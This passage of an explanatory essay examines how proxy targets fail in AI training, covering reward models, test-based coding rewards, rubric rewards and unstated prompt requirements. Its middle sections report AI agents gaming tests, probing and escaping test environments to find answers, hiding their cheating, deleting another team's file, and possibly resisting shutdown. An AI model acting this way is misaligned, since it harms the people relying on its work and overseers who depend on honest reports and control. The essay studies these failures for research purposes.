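A lead of two points means a probability of 88 per cent. The engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

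A reward model's score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and it has confounders. Suppose people always choose the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. A reward model that used only length would predict 80 per cent of their choices without having learned anything about accuracy. Nobody would notice until a chatbot trained on the score began to pad its answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting and flattery among the features that reward models mistake for quality.

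They separate causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones, which only tend to accompany good answers. Engineers could try to list the spurious attributes and correct for each, but there may be a great many, and some will be unknown. Srivastava and colleagues therefore work from the causal ones, in three steps:

1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for a question.
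2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible, for example by introducing a factual error. The reward model trains on the pair, with the better version marked as the winner.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and mark them as tied. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model learns not to prefer the longer or neater one.

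The method follows the same logic as experiments with matched CVs, in which researchers changed the name and kept the qualifications the same. It raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 per cent on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, and by up to 13.2 per cent on safety questions. The gains also held as the reward model picked the best from a growing number of answers. This result matters more because a larger selection is more likely to include an odd answer that scores well for a bad reason.

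Even so, picking from a fixed set of answers puts less pressure on a score than training a chatbot to raise it. In correcting a misaligned measure, the method also risks creating an incomplete one, because a language model has to list what makes an answer good, and the reward model gets no extra training in recognising anything the list omits. An attribute such as length is also not always spurious, since someone who asks for a 50-word summary wants that length.

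### Code that passes its tests

Models learning to write software are now commonly rewarded when their code passes tests, short programs that programmers use to run code and compare its output with the correct result. Code that fails a good test does not do the job, so passing looks much more like a component than a preference score does.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied what passing a benchmark's tests does not measure. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to grade each solution. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of these problems, along with 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know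 whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They approved only 68 per cent of the human solutions, so METR divided every approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent approval, for example, would score 50 per cent.

After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. This is stronger evidence than METR's comparison from 2025, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, although those tasks were far larger. (The human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study.)

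The maintainers rejected solutions for reasons that show the tests were both incomplete and misaligned. Some solutions fixed the problem but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere. The tests left out these requirements. Other solutions passed the tests without fixing the problem at all, so the tests do not always measure their intended component accurately.

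METR's results do not establish that training on tests makes models neglect tidiness, because METR measured finished models without knowing how much of their training had used tests as a reward. Most of the improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the tests did not measure. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so current models may do better.

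According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests from open-source projects can also be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. A solution can therefore achieve the goal and still fail such a test. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems in its sample, where maintainers approved solutions that the tests had rejected.

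### Passing without solving

A model can also make tests pass by cheating, much as the ambulance contractor fitted smaller tyres. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on more than 20,000 AI agents based on six leading models.

When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

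Other evaluators have found models taking answers from places they were not meant to look. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents doing this on SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

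Cheating can distort a score considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on similar tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

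The latest cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
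| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Current training therefore does not always produce frequent cheating, though a model that rarely cheats in 25 scenarios may cheat more often in others.

These rates combine the two faults. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, which exploits a misaligned measure, as well as crossing boundaries and undermining the purpose of the task. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent did free up the space, but its target left out the other team's need for the file.

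Users' complaints suggest that omissions may be the more common problem in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, but 622 as destructive actions and 1,566 as overeagerness. But people notice a missing file more easily than a faked test, so the collection probably understates cheating.

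A principal can try to close such gaps by stating what she forbids. When Kouremetis listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test.

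## Listing the requirements, and who has to meet them

Warnings like Kouremetis's can forbid only what somebody has thought of. Anyone who repairs a target by adding requirements faces the same problem, because nobody can list every requirement. AnthonyMouse thinks a short list is often enough.

### A short list

On this view, a target that covered every component would escape Goodhart's law, but nobody could write one because it would have far too many components. People meet many of these by default or with little effort, especially the ones everyone takes for granted, so the principal needs to list only the requirements that are both important and hard to satisfy. The spaceship buyer should list speed, food and a working air supply, but she need not ask for doors wide enough to walk through.

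But the defaults have to be very reliable. Suppose a ship has 100 requirements, the buyer lists the 20 hardest, and the builder has a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of the other 80 by default. If the failures are independent, the ship has only a 45 per cent chance of meeting all 80. Most of the failures would be trivial, but one leaking airtight door could kill everyone aboard, and airtight doors would not be on the list because they are easy to make. A buyer who follows AnthonyMouse's advice should probably also list the requirements whose failure would be fatal, even if they are easy to meet.

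AnthonyMouse says the remedy works only when the person who sets the target also has to meet it. Someone building a ship for herself will not save weight by making the doors too thin. But a buyer who hires a builder "can't take anything for granted", because the builder can take advantage of anything the buyer left out.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives a reason to distrust defaults even when nobody means to take advantage. In a passage that Neth quotes, he warns that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", because a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values.

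Russell and AnthonyMouse seem to have different optimisers in mind. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge starts from bridges she knows, which have handrails and can withstand a gale, and looks for steel she can remove. A program that searches every arrangement of steel for the lightest one that can carry 40 tonnes has no such starting point. It will leave out the handrails and any beam that matters only in high winds. A list of requirements that is long enough for the engineer may be much too short for the program. It may also become too short for the engineer if her pay depends on how much weight she saves.

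A principal may also leave out an outcome because she wrongly thinks it is impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a robot that can jump onto a table when its owner assumes it cannot. In another of their examples, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. If the supervisor has mixed up the switches, any reward that looks right to her will send the robot to the unsafe state. A longer list of rewards would not help her, because her mistake is about the switches.

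### What contracts leave out

Economists and lawyers have long studied contracts that do not cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. But people cannot foresee every circumstance, careful drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

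Yet people hire strangers all the time. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase is in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't affect the reward. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

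AnthonyMouse's limit is therefore too strict for people. A spaceship builder is a separate agent, but he has good reason to make the doors airtight even if the contract does not mention them, because a court could hold him liable and other buyers would avoid him. The buyer can rely on courts, other customers and the builder's conscience to enforce ordinary requirements, but not an unusual one that nobody else would guess, such as arriving within fifty years.

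The right implied terms depend on the circumstances, so a standard list would sometimes give a robot the wrong ones. A general rule against disturbing the surroundings would protect the vase, but the vase matters little if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect that AI systems will need some way to work out what the surrounding rules and customs require.

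A principal can also shorten the list by giving the agent a stake in the whole result. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent, because an owner who bears all the costs and keeps all the profit needs no list of requirements. The spaceship buyer could do something similar by making the builder travel on the ship. The exact equivalent for an AI system would be a reward that includes everything its designers value, but they cannot write that down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest partial versions. For example, software that tags photographs for a social network could also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and good publicity. An offensive tag that nobody had thought to forbid would then reduce the software's reward. But many other things affect these proxies, so the reward would also rise or fall because of events the software had nothing to do with.

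### Turning a list into a score

A principal with several requirements has to decide how to combine them. If an option scores *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ on three requirements, a weighted sum is:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

An optimiser can then trade one requirement for another at a fixed rate, however little of the first is left. The principal could instead set a floor for each requirement and reject any option that falls below one. This protects the minimum, but the optimiser can cut anything above its floor and gains nothing by exceeding it. A geometric mean is a compromise:

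(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)^(1/3)

When the scores are multiplied together, the same percentage change in any score has the same effect on the total. An extra unit has a larger effect on a requirement with a low score, and a zero on any requirement makes the total zero.

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines a country's health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The index was the ordinary average of the three until 2010, when the programme switched to a geometric mean. The table compares two invented countries.

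| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Education | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Floor of 0.4 for each | Passes | Fails |

Under the old formula, country B's good health made up for its low income, and adding 0.1 to any of the three components raised its score by 0.033. Under the new formula, adding 0.1 to income raises the score by 0.073, while adding 0.1 to health raises it by only 0.018, so the government has most reason to work on its weakest area.

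The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula values long life much less in poor countries than in rich ones. Suppose a very poor country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0.1 for income. Life expectancy then drops by more than six years, which lowers the health score to 0.4, while income grows by a little over a fifth, which raises the income score to 0.13. The ordinary average falls from 0.33 to 0.31, but the geometric mean rises from 0.271 to 0.275. Ravallion thought another formula could have penalised imbalance without implying such trade-offs.

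The geometric mean gives the most weight to the score closest to zero, and which score that is depends partly on where the designers put zero. Country B's income matters so much because it is near the bottom of their scale. A principal who uses this rule should therefore work out what it would let an optimiser give up in a few realistic cases, as she would with weights.

### Checklists as rewards

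Engineers now use lists of requirements to train chatbots on questions that have no single correct answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. Another model checked the chatbot's answer against them. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. An answer could therefore more than make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting four optional ones.

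On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, models trained with the best version of the checklists scored up to 31 per cent higher than models trained on the judge's overall mark out of ten. A single general list for every question did worse because it missed what particular questions required. Lists also worked better when the model writing them was given a good answer. In the best version, the judge read the whole list and gave one mark. Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights "can be brittle".

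But HealthBench also uses checklists, so a chatbot might score well on it by learning to satisfy checklists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for two faults. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it does not meet, which makes the measure misaligned, or the list may omit something that matters, which makes it incomplete. They had three stronger models check the judge's decisions for errors.

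With a weak judge, the errors grew as training continued. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The more accurate judge removed much of the misalignment, but the list was still incomplete. The three models preferred the trained chatbot's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when they used the list, but preferred the untrained chatbot's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

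On seven-point scales, the trained chatbot's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. About 90 per cent of the weight in the lists rewarded the chatbot for including something, and about 9 per cent for avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and they trained only one chatbot in each setting.

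*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. In its experiments, a small chatbot was trained on the same medical criteria, combined in different ways. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed checklists. Appropriateness is the score on other criteria written by doctors, such as whether urgent advice is easy to find, which were not used in training.

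| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| The same, with all criteria in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

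A weighted sum of criteria lets a chatbot make up for a missed decision with reminders to drink water, which are much easier to get right. When a user wrote that her baby had a fever, the chatbot trained on a weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek medical care. Grouping the criteria works like a set of minimum requirements, and it recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording any criteria.

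None of the trained versions came close to the untrained chatbot's 54.1, even though that chatbot's cautious answers failed most of the checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to adding up the groups' scores, which still lets the chatbot gain by writing more. But appropriateness was no higher when all the criteria were in one group, with no separate scores to add. The lists' omissions probably explain much of the gap, as Mahmoud and colleagues would expect.

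Floors also made learning harder. With only one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, so the training algorithm could not rank them. The weighted sum does not always do harm. In creative writing, the chatbot trained on it did better than the untrained one on the corresponding measure of appropriateness.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of the criteria at random at each training step. Like the random weights that Ederer and colleagues studied, this may discourage the chatbot from specialising in a few easy criteria, but it cannot reward a requirement that is never on the list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing the lists before training.

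### Requirements that nobody states

People also give lists of requirements to trained models, in written instructions, or prompts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated some of the requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

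In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, at 70.7 per cent, and only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The models' default behaviour was therefore least reliable in the unusual cases that a person writing a prompt is also most likely to forget.

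The defaults could also disappear when a company updated its model, and large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, for example, the model became 48 per cent less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A developer who had tested the old model and left this requirement out of the prompt would have had no reason to expect the change.

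Listing every requirement in the prompt did not ensure that the models met them all. The models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt listed 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 per cent of the time on average, so it missed about three per answer. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also missed some that had no obvious conflict. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably follow longer lists and meet more requirements that the prompt leaves out.

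AnthonyMouse's short list fits these results fairly well. Yang and colleagues used a program to choose which requirements to state, which raised accuracy by 3.8 per cent and cut the length of the prompts by more than 40 per cent. People chose less well, since the models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts without being told. But the program could find the best short list only because the researchers had already written the full list and a way to check every item on it, so a short list may not save the principal much work, even though it saves the model some.

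### The same person or a separate agent

A model that warns a traveller about storms without being told to seems to behave like someone meeting a target she set herself. But inferring all of its user's wishes would not be enough for a model to satisfy AnthonyMouse's condition completely. Someone who sets her own target knows what she has taken for granted and also has no reason to exploit it. Understanding the user's wishes gives the model only the knowledge. A dishonest builder, for example, may know that the buyer wants airtight doors and still not provide them.

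In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) apply this to people who give tasks to AI agents. A user's intention includes things she assumes and options she has ruled out, and her prompt conveys only part of it. In their view, an agent that satisfies the prompt but violates the intention is doing the same thing as a system that exploits a flawed reward in training. The user may not be able to tell from the result whether the agent misunderstood her or just took the easiest route.

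Telling the agent about the requirement gives her some evidence, because an agent that did not know should now comply, while one that is pursuing something else has reason to look for another gap. The fall in cheating after Kouremetis's warnings suggests that many agents had not known, or had not been sure, what was forbidden. But the threat of automatic failure would also deter an agent that had known all along.

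The checklist experiments are more informative. The small medical chatbot had picked up good defaults from earlier training, so at first it met many of the doctors' criteria even though nobody had stated them. Further training on a weighted sum that left those criteria out removed many of these defaults and more than halved its score.

A short list of requirements is therefore much safer in a prompt than in a reward, even if the model understands the unstated requirements equally well in both cases. A prompt adds to what the model already does, but training on a reward changes what the model will do in future, and anything the list omits can be lost because it doesn't affect the reward.

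Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support this distinction. An employee arrives with her own interests, while an AI system's designers choose its goal, so in principle it should cooperate with them. But if the reward they give it differs from what they value, it will try to score well on that reward even against their interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic", even if it never deceives anyone or resists being switched off. By this standard, a model being trained on an incomplete reward is a separate agent, however well it understands people. A finished model following a prompt can be closer to the same person, if its training rewarded it for doing what people meant.

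A principal can test whether an agent meets an unstated requirement by making that requirement inconvenient. In Gray Swan's storage task, for example, an agent could free up space by deleting another team's file. If it leaves the file alone and reports that it could not free up enough space, that is better evidence than if it leaves the file alone when there is plenty of rubbish to delete. It also helps if the agent can ask the principal about the file, because she may not have known it was there.

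### Revising the target

A principal who cannot write a complete list in advance can change it as she learns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the principal can give the robot a new target at regular intervals or switch it off. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy something she values for a tiny gain on its target. They therefore assume that the robot reduces an unlisted attribute only when it must do so to increase a listed one.

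The principal then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly how much her utility would rise if the robot spent one more unit of resources on it. In symbols, the sensitivity of attribute *i* is:

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

If the target contains the most sensitive attributes, the robot's first small steps will raise her utility, because it moves resources to where they do more good. She has to change the target before further steps lower her utility.

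She can do better still if the robot can also hold the unlisted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that she will then approach the best feasible state if she always targets the most and the least sensitive attributes together. The proof assumes compactness and that an additional unit of an attribute does not become more valuable, or require fewer resources, as she gets more of it.

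In their recommendation system, for example, the limit on the squares of the four attributes means that the most sensitive attribute is always the smallest. In the table's simplified version of the method, the robot finishes with one pair before starting on the next.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After targeting revenue and well-being | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
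| After targeting engagement and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No feasible state has a total above 20. With a fixed target of revenue plus engagement, the same system ended at 14.1.

Neth objects that the method assumes away the problem it is meant to solve. The principal must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them may be included in the target at some point, but people use proxies because they cannot measure everything. In this example, she would have to measure the community's well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call extremely challenging. She would also need to know how each attribute affects her true utility, and the robot would have to hold constant some things that nobody can measure. Neth also rejects the assumption of compactness, but accepts the broader point that changing a target can sometimes prevent harm.

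Neth's own advice is to stop when things get worse and look for a better target. This does not guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things may get worse immediately. But to follow the advice, the principal needs to know only whether her situation is improving, not by how much.

Even that can be difficult. The damage may come late, as it may have in the British doctors' scheme, where unrewarded care fell behind its trend only after the first year. Something unrelated to the target may also make things worse, or hide the harm the target does. Neth adds that institutions may have legal reasons to carry on, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

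The target itself usually gives no warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained new medical chatbots on the weighted sum, and appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Engineers watching only the checklist score would have seen an improvement. They could have stopped in time only by checking criteria they had kept out of the reward. A principal may therefore want to keep a few important requirements off her list of targets and monitor them for signs of trouble, although the optimiser then has no direct incentive to meet them.

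Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources to compute. They measured how closely the chatbot's ordinary answers resembled those it would give if it could see the checklist. With a weak judge, the resemblance stopped increasing at about the time the stronger models' scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Engineers can use this plateau as a warning that a chatbot is exploiting the judge's mistakes. The measure is unlikely to reveal something missing from the checklist, because it compares the chatbot's answers only with answers that follow the checklist.

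Whoever notices the harm also needs the power to act on it. AnthonyMouse argues that the damage grows with the size of the bureaucracy. Someone who sets her own target can drop it as soon as she sees it causing harm, and an employee who talks to her boss every day can ask him to change it. In a large organisation, the staff who see patients dying may have no authority over the target, and the officials who set it may be in another state. Neth's advice is therefore most useful where the people who see the results can suspend the target themselves.
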